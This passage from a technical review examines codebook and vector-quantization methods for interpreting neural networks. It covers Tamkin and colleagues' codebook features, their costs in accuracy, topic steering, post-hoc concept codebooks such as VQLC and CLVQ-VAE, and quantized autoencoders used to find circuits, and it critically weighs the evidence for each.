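Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it activates on only one state or one combination of state and digit. They found very high purity in the first layer and lower purity in later ones. By "first layer" they presumably mean layer 1, since the MLP block in layer 0 receives only the current digit. Purity is a somewhat generous measure because it counts codes rather than states. If 90 states each had their own code and the other ten shared one, 90 of the 91 codes (99%) would be pure, even though a tenth of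 the states had no code of their own.

To find out which situations share a code, Tamkin and colleagues compared the predictions that follow from them. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of ln(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. Combinations of state and digit that activate the same code had much more similar next-token distributions than random pairs did. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the later layers are shifting from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

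The structure of the task makes this plausible. Among a state's ten random successors, about four will typically start with a digit that no other successor shares. If 57 is the only successor of 40 that starts with 5, then the digit after 40-5 must be 7. The next digit is certain in this way for roughly 400 of the 686 combinations. Since there are only ten possible digits, dozens of these combinations lead to the same prediction, and the last MLP block can give them all one code without increasing the loss. In a random machine of this kind, the 786 situations lead to only about 200 different next-token distributions. The last MLP codebook has 247 active codes, which is not far from what one would expect if it mostly stored predictions. The match could also be a coincidence, since some of the active codes follow no clear pattern.

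Models without codebooks behave similarly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of sequence model to predict moves in the board game Othello and in a simple task where an agent moves along a line. They then finetuned the models on small new datasets to see which states the models treated alike. All of the models treated different states more similarly when those states allowed the same next moves, as the three middle positions on a line of five do (left, right or stay). One model often reconstructed the Othello board incorrectly, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

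Next-token training thus rewards a model for separating states only as far as its predictions require. The choice of layer matters to a researcher who wants to read the state from the codes, because a code in layer 1 will often identify the state, while a code in layer 3 may only show what the model is about to write.

### Swapping the codes

To test whether the rest of the network uses these codes, Tamkin and colleagues ran the model to a position where the machine was in one state, replaced the active codes with those for another state, and recomputed the rest of the forward pass. If the network uses the codes as their labels suggest, the model should predict the successors of the new state.

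*Codebook Features* measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's prediction after the swap and its usual prediction for the new state, then divided it by the JSD before the swap. A result of 1 means the swap had no effect, and 0 means the prediction fully matched the usual one for the new state. For example, suppose the old state leads to the digits 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the new state leads to 2 and 3 with equal probability. The JSD before the swap is 0.35. If the swap changes the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 to 10%, 50% and 40%, the JSD falls to 0.037, and the result is 0.11.

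Replacing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state, on average over 500 random state transitions. Replacing state-plus-digit codes had an even stronger effect, making the prediction nearly identical to the target.

Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, and so did changing all the attention layers. Each MLP block adds its own code to the residual stream. If a researcher changes only the code in layer 1, the stream still contains the original digits, and the blocks in layers 2 and 3 can use them to select codes for the old state. The final prediction depends on the sum of the three codes, two of which would still be for the old state. To move the model from state 40 to state 59, a researcher has to find the code for 59 in each MLP codebook and insert all three. Testing the codes one at a time might wrongly suggest that they hardly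 matter.

The experiment shows that the MLP codes as a group control the next prediction. They may not represent anything more about the state, because a code that only meant "the next digit is 7" would also pass the test. The test also compares the result with the model's own prediction for the new state, so a swap can succeed even where that prediction is wrong.

### The cost in accuracy

The model with the readable codes is also the least accurate of the six that Tamkin and colleagues compare in their main results for this task:

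| Codebooks on | k | C | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP blocks (analysed) | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
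| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

In the analysed model, next-token accuracy drops by only about one percentage point, but the share of invalid transitions rises from about 3% to 36%.

Even 63.65% may overstate the model's performance. The training log of *output_toy*, a model released on Hugging Face, contains exactly the same loss, accuracy and share of valid transitions at step 15,500. That share is the highest of the 40 evaluations in the log, and most of the later ones are between 56% and 61%. A final evaluation with the same loss, probably of the same checkpoint, gives 56.34%.

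In the log, the first transition in each generated sequence was valid 96% of the time at step 15,500 and 88% in the final evaluation. So the model has learned much of the transition table, and most of its errors come later in a sequence. The loss of 1.269 per token is consistent with this. It amounts to 2.54 per transition, which is 0.24 above the minimum of ln 10, so on real sequences the model must assign at least e^(−0.24), or about 79%, of its probability to valid successors on average. It does worse on sequences it generates, perhaps because an invalid transition creates a context that never occurred in training and leads to further errors.

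Tamkin and colleagues measured purity on the first two or three digits of a sequence, where the model is most reliable, so the codes may be less pure fifty states later.

Accuracy probably dropped because training did not find a solution that the model had the capacity to represent. One choice among 10,000 codes can carry over 13 bits, and distinguishing 786 situations takes fewer than 10 bits. In principle, the last MLP block could work as a lookup table with one code per situation.

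None of these models is accurate, fully discrete and very sparse at the same time. Increasing k restores accuracy but makes the codes harder to interpret. At k = 128, each codebook sums as many codes as an MLP output has entries. The attention-only model is accurate even at k = 1, but its MLP blocks, where the state codes were found in the other model, output ordinary dense vectors.

### Does the codebook overcome superposition?

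Tamkin and colleagues report that the machine has 100 states and each MLP layer has 128 neurons, so a network could give each state its own neuron. Only the 686 state-plus-digit combinations outnumber the neurons. Yet in the published abstract, they describe the machine as having "far more hidden states than neurons" and conclude that their method overcomes superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons.

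Even these need not be separate features in the original network. It could represent "state 40, then 5" with three features, one for each digit and its place, and 30 such features would cover every combination. With k = 1, an MLP codebook cannot add three codes together, so it needs one code for the whole combination. Some of the codes may therefore represent combinations that the network learned only because of the codebook, rather than features it had already stored in superposition.

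The task is also easier because the machine is never in two states at once, so the features for different states don't interfere with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on a harder problem. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, which used a fixed k, recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. When all features were equally common, the fixed-k design recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none.

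These numbers don't show that codebooks are better than SAEs. A codebook with k = 1 would do badly on Korznikov and colleagues' data, since it would need a separate code for every set of 20 features. But tests with known variables are valuable because, as their results show, a method can reproduce most of a hidden state and still miss nearly all the features behind it.

A codebook does not guarantee readable codes. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined a game-playing agent that turns each image into a combination of codes from a codebook of 512. For each code, they cut out the parts of the images most connected with it and used an image-recognition network to measure how similar these cut-outs were. A handful of codes consistently matched things like grass, water or stone, but most were hardly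 more consistent than random cut-outs. The measure is imperfect because the network was trained on photographs rather than game graphics.

Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to how the agent learns. It has to rebuild the whole image from many codes together, and each code can draw on information from the entire image, so no single code has to represent one object. In TokFSM, by contrast, one variable determines the prediction, and a codebook with k = 1 has to express that variable in a single code.

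## Codes in language models trained on stories and Wikipedia

Ordinary text has no single hidden variable that determines what comes next, and nobody can list in advance the features a model should learn from it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore studied their natural-language models by reading examples of text where a code was active and guessing what the code meant. They tested some of these guesses by switching codes on while the model generated text.

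"Codebook Features" used two language models, both small even for 2023. One has a single layer and 21 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. The other is the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, finetuned on WikiText-103.

### The cost in prediction

| Text | Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Ordinary, before finetuning | 1.82 | 56.22% |
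| TinyStories | Ordinary, finetuned | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories | Codebooks on heads, k = 8 (analysed) | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories | Codebook on MLP block, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText-103 | Ordinary 410M, finetuned | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText-103 | Ordinary 160M, finetuned | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| WikiText-103 | Codebooks on heads, k = 8 (analysed) | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText-103 | Codebooks on heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
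| WikiText-103 | Codebooks on MLP blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| WikiText-103 | Grouped codebooks on MLP blocks, 16 × (k = 64) | 2.57 | 48.46% |

On TinyStories, both codebook models beat the pretrained model they started from, but they had also trained for another 100,000 steps, so the finetuned ordinary model is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the model with codebooks on its attention heads has a loss 0.09 higher and accuracy 1.4 percentage points lower, while the model with a codebook on its MLP block does no worse. The MLP result is not very surprising, because the model has only one MLP block and its output goes only to the final matrix, so the errors the codebook introduces don't affect any later layers.

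Codebooks raise the loss more in the 24-layer model. With eight active codes per head, the loss rises from 2.41 to 2.74, so the typical probability of the right token falls by about 28%. An ordinary Pythia model with 160 million parameters reaches 2.72 on the same text. Adding the codebooks therefore raises the loss about as much as switching to a model two-fifths the size, even though they make the network larger. Longer training might narrow the gap, because the codes were trained on only about 490 million tokens.

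Raising k to 64 recovers more than half of the lost performance, but each head then sums 64 codes to produce a vector of 64 numbers, which is hardly sparse. The grouped MLP codebooks reach a similar loss and are just as dense. A single codebook per MLP block performs worst, and its loss corresponds to a 46% drop in the typical probability of the right token.

In their summary for FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. The analysed WikiText model loses 3.8 percentage points, which is 7.6% of its original accuracy, so the claim holds for this model only if it refers to percentage points. Using single MLP codebooks lowers accuracy by 8 points. Differences of half a point mean little, because the same attention model scores 46.68% in the main results and 46.16% in the ablation experiments, and Tamkin and colleagues do not explain why.

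The codebook models still write largely grammatical text. Given the opening "The war was fought", the attention model wrote about France, the British Empire and the Axis powers, but its facts were unreliable. For example, it described the victorious Allies as suffering a terrible defeat. The ordinary model's text was also factually unreliable.

### What the codes respond to

In the WikiText model, code 7884 in head 12 of layer 7 is active on the names of months, in phrases such as "in August" and "until 8 December". Other codes respond to names that start with B (Bahamas, Boulting, Bockscar), years since 2000, units of area such as square miles, and evaluative words such as "excellent". In the TinyStories model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for fire, fighting, discovering something, speech that begins with "You", and negative emotions. The code for negative emotions is active on "scared",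 "nervous" and "fearful".

These labels are hypotheses, each based on a few passages. For example, the month code is labeled "months (after preposition)". Testing the "after preposition" part would require checking whether the code stays inactive when a month opens a sentence, which can't be determined from examples where the code is active.

A code is often active on a word next to the relevant one. The fighting code was active on "quarrel loudly" in one story, but in another, which described characters "fighting over the thread", it was active only on "the". Similarly, in an example from the Stanford AI Lab blog post, a code for finding things was active on "the" instead of "found".

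The position of the codebooks helps explain this. An attention head's code at "the" describes what the head has brought there from earlier positions, which can include the fact that someone was fighting two words earlier. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information in nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed. This makes codes harder to label, because one has to search the surrounding words for the concept, and a wider search makes it easier to find something that fits the label one already has in mind.

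It is also unclear how many codes are readable. Tamkin and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that most codes in their single-layer models had a comprehensible meaning but many in the larger models did not. The 24-layer model has 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes each, or 3.84 million codes. Many of these are probably dead, but the few published examples could still come from a small readable minority. The Stanford AI Lab post leaves open whether interpreting the other codes would take more human effort or a better training method.

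Factors other than depth may also explain the difference between the two models. Wikipedia covers far more subjects than stories for small children, so 10,000 codes per head may be too few. Tamkin and colleagues suggest trying larger codebooks. The one-layer model also trained on up to 4.9 billion tokens, ten times as many as the 24-layer model.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that the evidence for readable codes is mainly qualitative. They scored the neurons of their small TinyStories model automatically. A second language model writes an explanation of a neuron from examples, then uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scoring a random sample of codes this way would supply the missing percentage of codes that are readable, and it should be simpler than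 scoring neurons because the second model only has to predict whether a code is on or off.

### The comparison with neurons

Tamkin and colleagues made one quantitative comparison on the WikiText model. They collected codes that seemed to follow simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression (a search pattern for text) for each. The one for these years matches a 2 followed by three digits. They then treated the matches as the correct answers and measured how well the code, and the best neuron in the network, detected them.

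As with the state codes, they set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron detected the same share of matches as the code. On average, the codes had over 30% higher precision than the neurons.

The regular expressions are imperfect. The one for countries, for example, omits some countries and spellings, so when a code correctly activates on an omitted country, the activation counts as a false positive. This lowers the measured precision of both neurons and codes, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

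A bigger problem is that Tamkin and colleagues wrote the expressions for codes they had already judged readable. They acknowledge that this could favour the codes slightly, but the bias may be larger. A search through millions of codes for simple patterns will find some very clean ones, and the neurons then had to match concepts that were chosen because a code matched them. Searching the whole network for the best neuron for each concept helps, but the 24 MLP blocks have only about 98,000 neurons in total.

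A fairer test would fix the list of concepts before anyone looked at the codes, then search the codes and the neurons in the same way. Another useful test could start from the most readable neurons and look for codes to match them. The current result shows that some codes detect simple patterns much more precisely than any single neuron does, but not that a typical code is more readable than a typical neuron. Neurons are also a weak baseline, because superposition already implies that single neurons will be poor detectors. Comparing codes with features from a sparse autoencoder would be a harder test.

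### How topic steering works

Swapping state codes changed the model's predictions in the finite-state machine task. Tamkin and colleagues looked for a similar causal effect in text by steering the models towards chosen topics.

To find topic codes, the researchers selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage. This test would exclude a code for the word "goal" but keep one that stays on throughout an article about football. They then checked the candidates by hand and kept those that were also active on other passages about the same topic.

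They steered the models by switching these codes on at every token of the prompt and of the generated text. Each head in these models has eight active codes, and they tried two ways of replacing them. In the *one code* version, the topic code replaces the active code least similar to the head's output. In the *all codes* version, eight copies of the topic code replace all eight active codes.

| Text | Topic | Unsteered | One code (topic codes used) | All codes (heads changed) |
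|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Video game | 2.5% | 55% (18) | 75% (4) |
| WikiText-103 | Football | 7.5% | 47.5% (18) | 95% (8) |
| WikiText-103 | Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% (12) | 90% (5) |
| WikiText-103 | Song | 20% | 32.5% (17) | 85% (11) |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5% | 65% (8) | – |
| TinyStories | Slide | 2.5% | 95% (12) | – |
| TinyStories | Friend | 42.5% | 75% (9) | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0% | 90% (8) | – |
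| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5% | 100% (16) | – |
| TinyStories | Baby | 0% | 90% (15) | – |
| TinyStories | Princess | 40% | 87.5% (14) | – |

The percentages are the share of generated texts that mention the topic. Replacing all codes is a very small intervention, but it has a large effect on the WikiText model for every topic. For video games, overriding four of the model's 384 heads raised mentions from 2.5% to 75%.

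The name "one code" is slightly misleading, because when several topic codes belong to the same head, each of them replaces one active code. The 18 video-game codes are in four heads with a total of 32 active codes, so the one-code version replaces more than half of what those heads would have added. For songs, 17 codes replace 17 of 88 active codes. In the FAR AI summary, Tamkin and colleagues write that activating the code for a concept such as "dragon" makes the network write about dragons most of the time. That claim is based on a figure of 65%, which took eight codes.

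The all-codes version also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in training, because the layer normally picks eight different codes. Eight perpendicular codes of length 1 would have a sum of length √8, or about 2.8, while eight copies of one code have a sum of length 8. Codes selected for the same input probably point in similar directions, so the real difference is likely smaller, but the head may still write its topic unusually strongly. Choosing between one copy and eight is therefore a choice of magnitude, and for football it made the difference between 47.5% and 95%. This qualifies an advantage that Tamkin and colleagues claim for codebooks, that users don't need to try many magnitudes as they do when they steer by adding a vector to the hidden state.

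### How much the steering results show

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 generated texts per condition. If so, steering with one code raised the number of texts mentioning songs from 8 to 13 and the number mentioning movies from 11 to 17. Chance could easily produce these differences, but the other increases are too large for chance to easily produce.

The measure is crude. A text counts as a mention if it contains any word from a short list. The video game list contains only "game", so a report on a baseball game would count. The princess list is "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle". As printed, the patterns don't require whole words, so "king" would also match "looking" and "walking", which might explain why 40% of unsteered stories seem to involve royalty. In the football list, "league" would match "colleague". Unsteered texts benefit from the same false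 matches, so a jump from 7.5% to 95% is still strong evidence of an effect, but the absolute rates are a poor estimate of how many texts are about the topic.

The printed samples are more convincing than the word counts. Given the opening "The team won", the unsteered model wrote about a Grand Prix, while the model with the song codes switched on wrote that the team won a Grammy for best gospel album. With the football codes on, the model continued "The war was fought" with a passage about American football in 1946. Although the codes are on at every token, the topic often appears only many words later, at a point where it fits. This suggests that the codes shift the subject of the text rather than just raising the probability of one word everywhere.

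Steering seems to make the text less coherent, but nobody has measured by how much. Tamkin and colleagues describe the topics as entering the text in a largely natural way, but in their appendix they call the steered TinyStories samples "often incoherent". One steered story starts with a big cake that wants to escape, thinks about how to use the slide and asks his mother for help. The unsteered sample, about a girl who buys apples with her mother, makes sense throughout. An easy check would be to compare an ordinary language model's loss on steered and unsteered texts. Without such a check, we can't tell whether the all-codes version's higher rates come with worse writing.

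The researchers chose the codes by hand based on where they were active, and only then tested what they did, so the selection does not undermine the causal result. But it limits how far the rates generalize to other topics. The table's eleven topics are ones for which someone found suitable codes, and a user who wanted to steer towards tax law, for example, might find none. The only baseline is the unsteered model. Switching on random codes in the same heads would have shown how much of the effect depends on the particular codes, and a plain instruction in the prompt would have shown whether steering through codes has any practical advantage.

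### Scale and later work

These losses, accuracies and steering rates come from the 2023 preprint. In the abstract of the 2024 ICML version, Tamkin and colleagues report that they can also steer the gender of the pronouns a model writes. The largest model in that version still has 410 million parameters, and no one appears to have repeated the experiments on a larger language model since. In their 2026 survey of intrinsic methods, Gao and colleagues note that the models were small and the set of tasks limited, and they call the method's behaviour at larger scales "an open question".

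*CodeUnlearn* (2024), which adapts codebooks to make a language model forget chosen information, bears indirectly on that question. It places a codebook after the attention layer and the residual connection so that information cannot bypass it. It uses a single codebook rather than one for every head, on the grounds that separate codebooks let the model spread a representation over many combinations of codes. The steering results partly support this concern, since the song codes alone were spread over 11 heads. But activating only one code in the single codebook significantly reduced performance, so *CodeUnlearn* activates several, with some loss of clarity.

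The most similar work at a larger scale is *TopK Language Models* by Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025). They trained models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, with up to 24 layers and hidden states of up to 2,048 numbers. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps the 64 largest entries of the hidden state and sets the rest to zero. This builds a sparse code into the model, but it doesn't replicate codebook features. The remaining entries vary in size instead of being on or off, and because there is no separate codebook, each entry of the hidden state has to serve as a feature itself.

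The codebook constraint raises the largest model's perplexity on held-out text from 9.33 to 11.63. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this is equivalent to an increase of 0.22 in the loss. An ordinary 24-layer model with hidden states half as wide reaches 11.76, so here too the constraint worsens predictions about as much as a substantial cut in model size.

Takahashi and colleagues' question-answering results suggest that the constraint materially harms performance, although they conclude that it does not. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest model's accuracy falls from 64.1% to 32.6%, when guessing would give about 25%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it falls from 37.5% to 27.9%. A moderate rise in next-token loss can evidently accompany a severe loss of ability. Tamkin and colleagues evaluated their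 language models' performance only on next-token prediction, so they could have missed similar damage in the codebook models.

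## Codebooks fitted to a model after training

In the codebook models described so far, some components can pass on only codes, and training has changed the rest of the network to suit those codes. Fitting a codebook to a frozen model leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the codes describe the original network. It also takes little enough compute to use on larger models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

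In their ablations, Tamkin and colleagues fitted codebooks to frozen models, but they still ran the computation through the codes and lost much accuracy. The researchers discussed here keep the codes out of the model's computation, as with an SAE, so the model runs as before and the codes only record its hidden states.

This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it removes a useful check. When a codebook is on the model's own path, the loss rises if the codes omit information the later layers need. A codebook outside the model only has to rebuild hidden states, and the largest part of a hidden state may not be the part the model uses. Suppose the states are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), all equally common, and the output depends only on the sign of the second number. The best codebook with two entries is (10, 0) and (−10, 0). It reproduces 99% of the squared length of every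 state, but the code carries no information about the output. Four entries would be enough in this example, but real hidden states have far more independent properties than a single active code can record.

### Turning hidden states into concepts

Such codes can group tokens into concepts that a person can read. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC), Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fit 400 codes to the last-layer hidden states of a frozen model. They train a VQ-VAE to reconstruct each token's state from a single code. The method can replace codes that go unused for 100 training steps, and in the runs for which they report a count, at least 397 of the 400 codes ended up with tokens.

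A concept consists of the tokens that share a code and the average of their encoder outputs. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, one code for the Qwen model grouped baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, and another grouped football clubs such as Arsenal and Everton.

The researchers compared VQLC with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They used four models and three classification datasets (film reviews, toxic comments and AG News), for 12 settings in total. They finetuned BERT and RoBERTa, older models that process a whole text at once, for each task, and prompted Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which generate text, with the task.

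VQLC's clearest advantage is its lower memory use. With 500,000 token states from Qwen, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB, while k-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB for 200,000, and failed beyond that. The advantage over k-means probably depends on the implementation, since k-means can also process data in small batches.

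Four of the same researchers had earlier co-written *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called CLVQ-VAE. It assigns each token's state in a lower layer to one of 400 codes and trains a decoder to predict the states in a higher layer. The method uses two layers because the residual stream carries many features unchanged from layer to layer, so codes for a single layer may mostly describe information that is passing through. The lower and higher layers are 8 and 12 for BERT and RoBERTa, and 28 and 32 for Llama.

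The decoder is a six-layer transformer that also receives the lower layer's unquantized states. Garg and colleagues argue that this lets the codes represent mainly high-level concepts while the continuous states supply the details. But the continuous states already contain all the information in the codes, so the decoder could in principle ignore the codes. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the codes hold the important information.

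### Removing a concept

Both groups tested their concepts by removing a direction from a hidden state. If h is the state and v is the concept's vector, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

which has no component along v. Yu and colleagues apply this to the final state from which the model makes its prediction, then measure how much the model's confidence changes. Averaged over the three datasets, their results are:

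| Model | VQLC | k-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.574 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.142 |

VQLC has the largest effect in 7 of the 12 settings. Its average effect is 0.339, compared with 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for k-means. Two thirds of the gap to k-means comes from a single setting, BERT on AG News. The improvement on Llama is consistent across datasets, but the effects there are small. Elsewhere, the choice of method often matters less than details of the training. For Qwen on AG News, starting from random codes instead of the default codes raised VQLC's result from 0.195 to 0.226, a larger change than the difference between any two methods in that setting.

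This does intervene on the model's output, but it removes more than the concept. A concept's vector is an average, so it includes whatever all hidden states have in common. Suppose the first number is large in every state and the sign of the second determines the label. Removing v = (5, 2) from h = (5, 1) leaves about (0.34, −0.86), which nearly eliminates the shared part and flips the sign of the second number. The model's confidence would change a great deal even if v were a poor description of the label. Yu and colleagues also make this edit at the last layer, after which the model only has to convert the state into a prediction, so the result doesn't show whether earlier layers compute with anything like these 400 categories.

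Garg and colleagues find the token that most influenced the prediction, remove its code's direction from the sentence's state in the lower layer, and measure the accuracy of a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict the label from such states. This test measures the model's behaviour less directly, because it doesn't use the model's own later layers. CLVQ-VAE causes the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, clustering in 3, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in 2, and SAEs in 2, both on BERT.

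The most striking result is for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the edit lowers the probe's accuracy by 93%, to 5.9%. With only two labels, a probe with no information would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 5.9% means that the edited states still contain information about the sentiment, but the probe now usually predicts the opposite label, much as the sign flips in the example above.

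As a control, Garg and colleagues removed a random direction, which left BERT's accuracy on the film reviews at 82%. This control is weak because, in a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of a state's squared length, while the code nearest to a token's state probably accounts for much more of the sentence's state. Removing the code of an unrelated token would be a fairer comparison. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too coarse to detect changes in settings such as the codebook size. When they tried layers 4 to 8 of RoBERTa on the film reviews, removing the concepts even raised accuracy from 53% to 74%.

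### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with existing SAEs for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. In their main comparison, on Qwen, they assigned each token to its most active SAE feature, averaged the hidden states of tokens that shared a feature, and removed that average. VQLC had a larger effect on all three datasets, for example 0.296 against 0.058 on film reviews. It used about 400 concepts, while the SAE used 601 to 1,834.

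That procedure turns the SAE into a clustering method and discards all but one of its active features. A more natural test is to set the SAE's strongest features to zero and pass the decoded state on through the model. With the five strongest features, the results are closer:

| Model | Dataset | VQLC | SAE, five features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | AG News | 0.444 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.327 |
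| Qwen3.5-2B | Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AG News | 0.180 | 0.229 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Film reviews | 0.029 | 0.013 |

VQLC has the larger effect in four of the six cases. But the VQLC edit removes a whole average state, while the SAE edit removes only five features, so the two differ in both size and kind. The researchers also fitted VQLC to texts from the task but used ready-made SAEs. VQLC's larger effects could therefore mean that its codes fit the task better, or only that its edit was more destructive. Yu and colleagues treat the SAE as a complementary method rather than a direct competitor.

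### Whether people can read the codes

To judge readability, Yu and colleagues asked three language models to rank the concepts from each method by how well they explained a prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 settings. Yu and colleagues gave the ranking models at most ten frequent words or five sample sentences per concept, so the rankings could reflect whether a concept fitted the text but not whether the model being explained had used it.

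Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's output from the codes. They chose 19 film-review sentences, some of which the model had misclassified. For each sentence, they took the code of the most influential token and drew a word cloud of the other tokens with that code. Fourteen annotators saw only the cloud and guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's output 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, while random guessing would give 50%. With CLVQ-VAE, the annotators were also more confident and agreed with each other more (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement).

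This design is sensible because the annotators had to make predictions and couldn't just approve a plausible label. But the sample is small. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, so their 266 answers amount to little more than one answer per sentence, or roughly 15 correct out of 19 compared with 10. Chance could produce a difference of that size.

Some of the clouds suggest why the model made a mistake. One review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando, and the model classified it as negative. The cloud contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped", so the model may treat imitation as a fault. Testing this explanation would require changing the code while keeping the sentence fixed, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. The human study only tests whether the code and the prediction are correlated.

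### Integer codes and circuits

Codes can also help locate a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit lets GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Given "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed some milk to", the model should continue with "John", the indirect object.

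For the LessWrong post *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, O'Neill (2024) recorded GPT-2's hidden states at the last token of 500 such sentences and 500 other texts. He trained a VQ-VAE to give the state at each layer one code, so every text became a sequence of 13 integers. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the codes, then distinguished the two kinds of text perfectly on held-out examples.

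However, the tree had found something trivial. The other texts were random passages from the internet, and the most informative code was number 459 in the last layer. When O'Neill decoded it and converted the result into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all names, so the code only signalled that a name should come next.

O'Neill then used harder counterexamples, in which a third person hands over the milk and neither John nor Mary is the obvious answer. He also gave each attention layer and MLP block its own code, chosen from only 32. The tree was right 89% of the time, and its most important code belonged to attention layer 8. Earlier research had found heads in that layer that stop the model from repeating the name it has just read. Working backwards from this code, he found six important layers, all of which contained heads from the known circuit. The same search on the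 continuous hidden states matched the circuit less well, so the discrete codes seem to have made the search easier.

His interventions tested the layers but not the codes. He swapped codes and decoded the result outside the model, so the swaps could not affect later layers. Inside the model, he replaced the output of whole attention layers on eight prompts and confirmed that layer 8 mattered most. He wrote that he had not yet worked out how to isolate the single code. The code might represent the suppression of a repeated name, as he suggests, or just some other difference between the two sets of sentences.

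*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024), a follow-up paper, has the same gap. It replaced the VQ-VAE with a small SAE trained on only ten examples, and used the index of each attention head's strongest feature as that head's code. A head probably belongs to the circuit if it has many codes that appear only when the task is present. The method takes seconds and usually matched or beat slower methods at recovering three known circuits.

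To test their circuit for the indirect-object task, O'Neill and Bui kept 40 of GPT-2's 144 heads and replaced the activations of the others with activations from corrupted prompts. The right name scored 3.62 higher than the wrong one, slightly more than in the full model (3.55). When they kept 40 random heads from outside the circuit instead, the difference was −2.23. This is good causal evidence about the heads. The codes were used to find the heads, and O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the codes may be hard to interpret.

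### Codes as a measure of planning

For some purposes nobody needs to know what a code means. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, wanted to know how much a model's processing of a prompt already reflects tokens it will write later. One way to measure this is the mutual information between the hidden states for the prompt and those for a later token. But mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so they turned both sides into codes and counted how often each pair occurred:

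I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is 0 if the codes are independent. If each side has two equally common codes that always match, it is ln 2 nats, or one bit.

In one task, the codebook compressed all of a prompt's hidden states below the last layer, on average 591,360 numbers, into one of 256 codes. The length of the reconstruction error was 75% of the original's, so more than half of the squared length was missing. Across the tasks, the length of the error relative to the original ranged from 47% to 75% for prompts and from 21% to 49% for single states in the last layer.

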